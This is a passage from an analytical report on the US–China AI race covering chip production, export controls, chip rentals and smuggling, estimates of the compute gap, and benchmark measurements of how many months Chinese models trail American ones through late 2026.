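A factory can avoid much of this loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, but placing them one at a time is slower.

Heat is the other problem. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, or about 0.07 watts per square millimetre for a 137 mm² die. An AI chip that draws 500 watts through 800 mm² of logic produces about nine times as much heat per unit of area. Stacking the AI chip's two dies would halve the area through which heat can escape, and heat from one die would have to pass through the other. The stack would also have to carry far more current to the die further from the power supply. Huawei will have several generations of phone chips on which to improve its bonding, but it will learn much less about cooling from them.

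Nvidia is also working on stacking. Its Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly use two layers made with TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process. Epoch AI estimates that they would fit more than 500 million transistors into each square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for the unstacked Ascend 970 due that year. Nvidia could be selling stacked chips for two years before the first stacked Ascend arrives.

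## Where do Chinese developers get their compute?

Chinese developers use much more compute than Chinese factories supply. The rest comes from Nvidia chips that they bought legally, rented in other countries or got from smugglers. Estimates from late 2026 put American compute at roughly 6 to 10 times China's, a much smaller gap than in chip production, where Nvidia's output is 26 times Huawei's. But both governments are now reducing this foreign supply. The US restricted the rentals in November 2026, and China is holding back about 600,000 Nvidia chips that its companies want.

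### What each source supplies

Nobody publishes a full count. The table converts the available figures to H100-equivalents, and some of the conversions are rough.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips sold in China in 2025 | Under 0.4 million | IDC's count of cards, treated as H20s |
| Licensed H200s delivered in 2026 | About 0.1 million | Nvidia's reported sales |
| Huawei chips made in 2025 and 2026 | About 1.5 million | Estimated production, including chips with foreign parts |
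| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 1.2 to 1.9 million | SemiAnalysis's estimate of their power use |
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | Unknown | |

Other Chinese chipmakers add to Huawei's total, but at most roughly double it. The table also leaves out the A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before the controls of 2022 and 2023 took effect. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, attributes DeepSeek's success with R1 partly to a large purchase of chips just before the restrictions began. It estimates that China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024. The chips bought before the controls still work, but they provide a smaller share of China's compute each year because newer chips are so much faster.

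### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped Nvidia from selling it there. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* objected that blocking chips might gain the United States time but could not replace investment in American research and talent. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and pressing companies not to buy it.

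On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales, since the H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

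Under the conditions set out in the Federal Register, Nvidia may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. It must not take factory capacity away from chips for American users, and its Chinese customers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Washington also imposed a 25 percent tariff, which it can collect because the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

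AsiaOne reports that Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing also required import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026. Each company's American licence apparently covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That left Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, 600,000 H200s would draw nearly 800 megawatts.

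About that many Nvidia chips were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether sales would resume. The sales made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned as chief executive later in November, according to Nvidia.

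The reported numbers are hard to reconcile. If each of the ten approved buyers received 10,000 chips, the $2.4 billion works out to $24,000 a chip, which is believable. At that price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $14.4 billion, several times what Nvidia has reported in licensed sales to China. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or had recorded them under other countries, or Reuters's sources gave too high a number.

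### Why does Beijing refuse chips that its companies want?

If the number is right, the chips in Hong Kong have as much compute as all the chips Huawei makes in about eight months. Beijing is giving up a lot of compute by leaving them there, and people explain the decision in different ways.

One explanation is that Beijing is confident Chinese chips are now good enough. That is plausible for the H20, because Huawei and its domestic rivals have roughly replaced the compute lost without it. It is much less plausible for the H200, because Eric Xu has admitted that Huawei cannot meet domestic demand. Beijing may still be confident about domestic supply in 2030 and willing to accept a few years of scarce compute before then.

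Beijing could also be bargaining. As long as the H200s stay in Hong Kong, Nvidia has a reason to lobby Washington for better terms or a newer chip, and Beijing can let the chips in within days if it gets something in return. If so, the plan had not worked by December. Washington had offered no newer chip, and it issued the rule against overseas rentals just before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

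The best explanation for Beijing's limits on American chips is that it wants to protect domestic chipmakers. Reuters reads the stockpile as a sign that Beijing does not want to rely more on American technology. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note from Rhodium Group, describes Beijing as giving up American chips to push the country towards self-reliance. Beijing let in a small number of chips for the companies that needed them most, which it would have had no reason to do if it simply thought Chinese chips were good enough. It kept the rest out of mainland data centres, where they would compete with Huawei's Ascend chips.

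This explanation also has a problem, because Huawei already sells everything it can make, so keeping out H200s does not increase its sales in 2026. Huawei would benefit later if Chinese developers become locked in to its chips instead of Nvidia's and keep ordering them when supply improves. In the meantime, those developers have less compute than they would with H200s.

Part of the compute gap in late 2026 is therefore Beijing's choice, so dependence theorists can't attribute all of it to American restrictions. But Chinese developers still ask for Nvidia chips, which is some evidence against the scale theory.

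### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, an operator headquartered outside China could legally buy Nvidia servers, install them in, say, Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese company. The company sent its program and training data over the internet, paid for the computing time and downloaded the finished model. The distance hardly matters for training because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer.

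The operator had to be the owner. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy the same chips, even for a data centre outside China. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about this, and BIS settled it in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). (D:5 is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.)

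One of the best-known operators was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. It used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the compute to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department, which had been investigating Megaspeed, added it and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive American technology.

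Washington became more concerned about chip rentals after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips. Nvidia then told cloud partners abroad that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from customers outside China, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

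The rule of 19 November goes much further and addresses several ways around it. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator can't stay below the compute limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several data centres that function as one, because BIS adds their compute together. The rule also applies when an operator buys chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese one, and when a manufacturer has built the American chips into a foreign server.

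The rule is weaker against chips already in place. Operators that were serving Chinese customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and those that carry on without one risk losing access to future American exports. This is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips, but less so to one that is content with the chips it has. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge them.

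The market reacted within days. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order. Banks put loans for related projects on hold, and operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Rental prices for Nvidia's B300 fell, and Asian data centres looked for American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The size of these effects suggests that Chinese companies had been renting a substantial amount of compute before they left.

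Nobody has measured how much they were renting, but Rhodium Group's scenarios give some idea of what is at stake. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies keep renting through large American cloud providers, and the United States has 7 times as much compute as Chinese firms can use in 2027. In the other, Washington enforces its controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the ratio is 12. If American compute is the same in both, the stricter policy costs Chinese firms about two-fifths of their compute:

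1 − 7/12 ≈ 0.42

Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. Export controls are poorly suited to stopping this because the chips never leave the United States.

### Smuggled chips

In the same article, Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. A Blackwell system uses about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and a server of H100s about 1.3, so the estimate comes to between 1.2 and 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure exceeds Huawei's total output for 2026.

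Much of their public evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records server exports by the country it ships them to, while China records server imports by the country where they were made. A Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's data and an import from Taiwan in China's. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

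Most of that difference could in principle be legal trade, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, and would also include licensed H200s, which go through the United States. But servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes are worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers, and the average rose steeply in 2026.

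Nanos and colleagues use these statistics to estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of that went to eight-chip Blackwell servers at $400,000 per server, it would buy about 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents. That is equivalent to more than 60 percent of Huawei's production for the year. The estimate excludes rented chips and some other routes, including re-exports from the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes are the largest source.

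SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind these estimates, and outsiders can check only the public part. Even so, the trade records are better evidence than the anonymous accounts that most reporting on smuggling relies on. If the true figure is even half the estimate, smuggling is one of China's main sources of compute, and the restrictions have been much looser in practice than on paper.

### How large is the compute gap in use?

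Published estimates range from 5 to 1 up to 10 to 1, but they do not all count the same thing.

| Estimate | Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, for 2024 | 5 to 1 | Advanced AI chips in each country |
| Rhodium Group, December 2026 | 6 to 1 | Compute installed in the United States, and all compute available to Chinese firms |
| Dan Wang, November 2026 | 7 to 1 | "Compute capacity", with no method given |
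| Institute for Progress, December 2026 | 8 to 1 | The two countries |
| Forethought, October 2026 | 9 to 1 | The two countries |
| Institute for Progress, December 2026 | 10 to 1 | The five largest developers on each side |

Rhodium Group's ratio is low partly because it counts the chips that Chinese firms rent anywhere in the world but leaves out the data centres that American companies run abroad. A count of chips inside each country would also leave out the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and would give a higher ratio.

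The writer Dan Wang gives his figure in *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, and adds that the gap is still widening. He used to think that China's engineers and power plants gave it the long-term advantage, provided it could solve its chip shortage. He now expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, finds a wider gap in compute between the leading American and Chinese developers than between the two countries. This would mean that the top five American developers' share of their country's compute is about 1.25 times the top five Chinese developers' share of theirs. The AI Futures Project had expected compute to be more concentrated in China. In its scenario, China makes up for having less compute by gathering most of it into one national project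 from 2026.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an article for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) gives a national compute ratio of 9 to 1 but puts a leading American laboratory only about 3.5 times ahead of a Chinese counterpart. That lead is surprisingly small next to the Institute for Progress's ratio of 10 to 1. Both figures could be true if the Chinese laboratory has much more compute than its domestic rivals, or if the American laboratory has less than other American laboratories. The difference matters a great deal for the model gap, because each laboratory trains its models without its competitors' compute.

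All of these ratios are far below the 26 to 1 ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's for 2026. Foreign chips in China don't explain all of the difference, since Nvidia also sells to the rest of the world and Huawei is not the only Chinese chipmaker. But if we double Huawei's output to account for other Chinese chipmakers and assign three-quarters of Nvidia's to American buyers, the ratio is still about 10 to 1, before counting the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips lower the ratio further.

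Rhodium Group forecasts that with strict enforcement, the gap in 2030 would be 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. If Washington allows rentals through American cloud companies, the gap would be 5 to 1 with slow growth and 3 to 1 with quick growth. Quick growth in Chinese chip production would therefore help Chinese developers about as much by 2030 as continued access to American chips, though Chinese factories can't yet make that much difference in 2027.

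### Restrictions or money?

Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Chan told the House committee that Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese cloud companies as a group would spend $70 billion in 2025, a 65 percent increase, according to a DC Journal opinion article, *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*. If their spending grew by the same percentage in 2026, it would reach about $115 billion, or about 18 percent of what the four American companies planned to spend.

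Capital spending is an imperfect measure of what a company pays for compute. It includes land, buildings and warehouses but leaves out the cost of renting compute. A Chinese company that trains its models on rented servers in Malaysia may therefore spend heavily on compute without adding much to its capital spending.

The AI Futures Project offers a way to separate the two causes. It estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips, and that the restrictions made compute about 60 percent more expensive for them than it would otherwise be. If Chinese companies would have paid American prices without the restrictions, the gap in new compute is

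4 × 1.6 = 6.4

which is close to the estimates of compute in use. Without the restrictions, and with the same spending, it would be 4. On these figures, most of the gap comes from money, as Chan's emphasis on scarce capital would suggest.

But the restrictions also affect how much companies spend, as McGuire argued, and the H200 episode partly supports this. Large Chinese companies wanted more of the chips than Beijing would let in, so at least some had money they could not spend as they wished. Start-ups, however, have less cash and lower revenue than their American rivals, and many would be short of compute even if chip sales were unrestricted.

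The 60 percent figure also covers a period when foreign chips were fairly easy to get. If Chinese developers lost access to rented and smuggled chips, they would have to rely much more on Huawei, whose Ascend 950DT, at September's price, costs about six times as much as Nvidia's B300 for the same compute. If the fourfold difference in spending stayed the same, the gap in new compute would be about 25 to 1, and higher chip prices would account for more of it than lower spending.

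## How far behind are Chinese models?

On the broadest tests, the best Chinese models of 2026 were about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Headlines have put the gap at a few weeks to nine months, or at 3 percent. The shortest estimates come from narrower tests, the nine-month figure is a forecast, and a percentage can't be converted into time. The gap is smaller than it was in early 2024, but on most measures it has changed little since the end of 2025.

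### What a gap in months means

Analysts measure how far behind a Chinese model is by finding the last date on which the best American model was no better and counting the months since then. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. If an American company released a much better model last week, the backward-looking gap would hardly change, but the forward-looking gap might grow by months. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure requires a forecast.

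The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. Suppose a new Chinese model matches an American one that is five months old. If no better Chinese model appears for another four months, the gap grows to nine months, then shrinks when one is released. The average gap over all days is therefore larger than the gap on release days, and a figure from launch week is usually the smallest.

### Epoch AI's index

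Developers and outside testers measure models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that every model attempts under similar conditions. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index, using item response theory. Exam designers use the same theory to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

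1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The slope describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

Epoch AI found that American companies had made every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The 14-month gap was for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, which no Chinese model beat until May 2024. Epoch AI counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point.

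Those figures stop in December 2025. But Epoch AI published newer scores at the end of May 2026, as part of a comparison of open and closed models. Applying the one-point rule to them gives these gaps:

| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model clearly ahead | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 4 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6 months |
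| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5 months |

These are release-day gaps, so they should be lower than Epoch AI's average over all days. They show no clear trend in either direction.

Estimates of the gap are also sensitive to small changes in scores. In Epoch AI's earlier data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and no Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, so the gap on the day V3.2 came out was seven and a half months. Epoch AI recalculates its scores when new results arrive, and a later recalculation raised V3.2's score by nearly two points. V3.2 then matched o3, and the gap for the same day fell to about four months. American progress comes in jumps, so a small change in a Chinese model's score can change the estimated gap by several months. A difference of a month or two between published estimates therefore means very little.

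### CAISI's tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI's method is a simpler version of Epoch AI's that works with individual tasks. It assumes that the probability of a model solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, with no separate slope.

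CAISI rates models on a scale like the one used for chess, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. This 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which came out eight months before V4.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field the same weight. The table shows what this means for each benchmark.

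| Benchmark | Task | Weight | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 20% | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 20% | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 10% | 78% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 10% | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Advanced science problems | 10% | 79% | 74% |
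| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 10% | 96% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | Advanced school mathematics | 20% | 98% | 96% |

V4 is close to GPT-5.5 on science, mathematics and one of the software tests. Nearly all of the eight-month gap comes from the first three rows, which carry half the weight. Someone who thinks hacking and abstract puzzles deserve less than 40 percent of the total could reasonably estimate a smaller gap. The hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking tasks and inferred the rest.

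On the other hand, the first and third rows measure performance on long tasks, which matter more for the economic and military uses of AI than school mathematics does. The mathematics contests have also become too easy to separate the best models. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used, are not public. V4 matched American models that were only about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

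Outsiders can't check a secret test, though, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI's results don't look slanted against Chinese models, since it also found V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Still, a reader could suspect that CAISI has a reason to find Chinese models weak, so Epoch AI's scores are a useful check from outside the government.

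CAISI said the American lead tends to be roughly eight months, which is a steady gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* nevertheless presented CAISI's V4 result as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground.

CAISI's second estimate, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), found that the model was about equal overall to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a gap of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which is only four months older.

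At least part of the improvement from eight months behind to six probably comes from CAISI's choice of benchmarks. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, where V4 had one of its worst results, and added a second hacking benchmark. On the tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 was barely better than V4. It scored 75 percent against V4's 74 on SWE-Bench Verified and 42 against 44 on PortBench, and it made a noticeable gain only on the hacking challenges, from 32 to 39 percent.

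### Gaps in percent

Stanford University's AI Index reported in April 2026 that the best American model had led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March. The figure compares their ratings on Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The American model was rated 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464.

But a percentage of such a rating has no meaning, because only the difference between two ratings affects the prediction. The chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

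1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The percentage gap between two Arena ratings depends on an arbitrary baseline, because Arena could shift every rating by the same number of points without changing any prediction. The American model's rating of 1,503 is 2.7 percent higher than the Chinese model's 1,464. Subtracting 1,000 points from both would make the gap 8.4 percent, and adding 1,000 would make it 1.6 percent. In all three cases, voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

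The 56 percent figure shows that people who use both models for everyday questions often can't tell which is better or don't agree. It doesn't measure how the models compare on work that most voters couldn't judge, such as finding a bug in a large program.

ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The article attributes the improvement largely to GLM-5.2, which CAISI found to be six months behind.

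Unlike Arena ratings, test scores have a true zero, but the percentage gap between two models' scores depends heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, V4's score is 55 percent lower than GPT-5.5's on the hacking challenges, 6 percent lower on GPQA-Diamond and no lower on one of the mathematics contests. As models improve, more of them get close to full marks on a given test, and the percentage gap shrinks even if the weaker models are as many months behind as before.

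The most widely repeated figure of the autumn has the same problem. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. The figure could be right, even though the Chinese state owns China Daily. A 3 percent gap on an easy set of tests is compatible with a lag of five months.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion in the larger version of DeepSeek V4. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that K3 came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also ranked first for code on Arena. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk as saying that the gap with the US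 had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

He was about right by the Artificial Analysis index, on which scaling01 calculated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American models with the nearest scores. But 58 percent of the index consists of short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. Artificial Analysis sets the weights by hand, and the index doesn't account for each benchmark's difficulty. scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness well but general ability poorly.

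scaling01 then used early results from Epoch AI and Moonshot to estimate K3's score on the Capabilities Index. The estimate was 155.5, with a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2. This put K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

K3 did much worse at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describe two main tests. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

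- In the first, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 did so in none.
- In the second, the model had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models managed six and seven.

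Moonshot's own results are good evidence that K3 had nearly caught up in coding, but not that it had done so in general. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agent work, and that none test hacking or very long documents.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and his best guess was six. He added that months are now "denser", with more progress in each. If so, Chinese models could fall further behind in capability even if the gap in months stays the same.

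### What distorts the figures

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, for instance by training it on similar tasks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers focus more on the public ones. Results on CAISI's two software benchmarks show this pattern.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (not public) | Difference |
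|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 33 points |

The Chinese models' scores fall the most between the two benchmarks, but Claude Opus 4.8's score falls nearly as much. Some of the drop must therefore come from the difference in tasks, since rewriting a whole program takes different skills from fixing a fault in one. Tuning probably inflates Chinese models' scores on public tests, but these two benchmarks can't show by how much.

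Effort has a similar effect, since a model that writes more text before it answers usually scores higher and costs more. Mowshowitz notes that K3's published scores all come from its maximum setting, which typically uses far more text than Fable or Sol use on similar tests. Flanders-China, citing Artificial Analysis, gives K3's average cost as $0.95 per task, compared with $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. K3 was much cheaper than Fable, the best American model, but only 10 percent cheaper than Sol, the second best, which also scored higher than K3.

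American companies also hold back some of their strongest models. Anthropic gave its staff a version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and released it to selected partners in April, but not to the public. The rankings that put K3 in third place left Mythos out. scaling01 estimated Mythos's score on Epoch AI's scale at about 161, one point above Fable 5.

An unreleased model like Mythos affects the forward-looking gap but not the backward-looking one, which depends on when American models passed the level that Chinese models have now reached. Based on the overall trend in Chinese models, scaling01 expected them to reach Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after that model's limited release. Based on Moonshot's trend alone, the date was December 2026.

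Release dates may also understate the backward-looking gap, because American companies may test their models for longer before release than Chinese companies do. scaling01 thinks this might add another month.

Some Chinese developers share this view. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned in early 2026 that the gap "may in fact be widening" because of unreleased American models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Officials from Alibaba and Tencent were also pessimistic and partly blamed the chip controls. But Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) mentions an analyst who suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips, so their statements are better evidence that they wanted chips than of how their models compared.

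The gap between open-weight and closed models also differs from the gap between Chinese and American models, though many reports treat them as the same. The two are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. But Alibaba sells some of its best models only as a service, so a comparison of open-weight models leaves them out, and it includes the open-weight models OpenAI has released. Timing matters too, since Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, so K3 was not open-weight at first.

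Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average between January and May 2026. It used a generous rule that counted an open-weight model as having caught up if there was at least a 5 percent chance that it was the better of the two. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average rose to six months. The gap was about 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI needed more than eight months to get from one to the other. The same data can support a gap of four, six or eight months, depending on how it is measured.

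### October to December 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so the gap on these tests was about four months. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held".

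This is the best evidence on Chinese models from the autumn, and it suggests that Moonshot improved quickly after K3's poor results in July. Mythos 5 is also newer than Mythos Preview, which scaling01 expected Moonshot to match only in December. But AISI tested only hacking, and its networks may not be hard enough to separate the best models. Neither model completed the hardest network, so AISI couldn't use it to tell which was stronger.

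The headlines reversed in late November, when *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months. It named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. The article reported no new measurement, and a nine-month gap would be only slightly larger than the one CAISI measured in April.

A statement from Moonshot gives some idea of how the gap might grow. The company expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to 12 or more if it loses all of its rented compute abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose that each of its models is five months behind on the day of release. With a new one every six months, its gap averages about eight months:

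5 + 6/2 = 8

If Moonshot released a new model every 12 months, its lag behind American models would average about 11 months, even if each new model were as close to them at release as before. The national gap would grow by less if other Chinese companies released good models in between, but several of them also rent chips abroad. Moonshot also has a reason to stress the harm of losing access to chips abroad, since it wants to keep that access.

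### Is the gap narrowing?

The answer depends on the measure and on the starting date.

| Measure | Earlier gap | Latest gap | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 14 months in early 2024, 4 in December 2025 | About 5 months (July 2026) | Narrower than in 2024, steady since late 2025 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight and closed models | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
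| CAISI, all fields | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) | Narrower, but with different tests |
| AISI, hacking by open-weight models | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | About 4 months (October 2026) | Narrower until July, then steady |
| Artificial Analysis index | About 3 months on the long-term trend | 1 to 2 months (July 2026) | Narrowing |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | 10 to 15% (the year to mid-2026) | 6% (June 2026) | Narrowing, but not a measure of time |

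The gap narrows most on measures that give the most weight to public tests, coding and everyday usefulness. Part of this narrowing is real, because Chinese models have become very good at coding, which many customers pay for. On broader or more private tests, the gap has mostly stayed between four and eight months, which is roughly what Chan told Congress in April and larger than Heim had expected.

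Extending the trends gives equally mixed results. scaling01 found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would never catch up on Epoch AI's index. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year (if Mythos Preview is included), Zhipu 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot about 14 each. At those rates, Moonshot would stay about as far behind OpenAI as it is now and fall further behind Anthropic. A single strong release can change a trend line, so these projections are weak evidence about 2027.

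The dependence theory predicts that the gap will widen as training takes more compute. No measure showed it clearly widening by the autumn of 2026, when the United States had several times as much compute as China. But all the models tested came from developers who could still rent American chips abroad. The operators who rented to them have until February 2027 to get a licence, so the first Chinese models trained without that compute will probably not appear until later that year.

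## Why is the model gap smaller than the compute gap?

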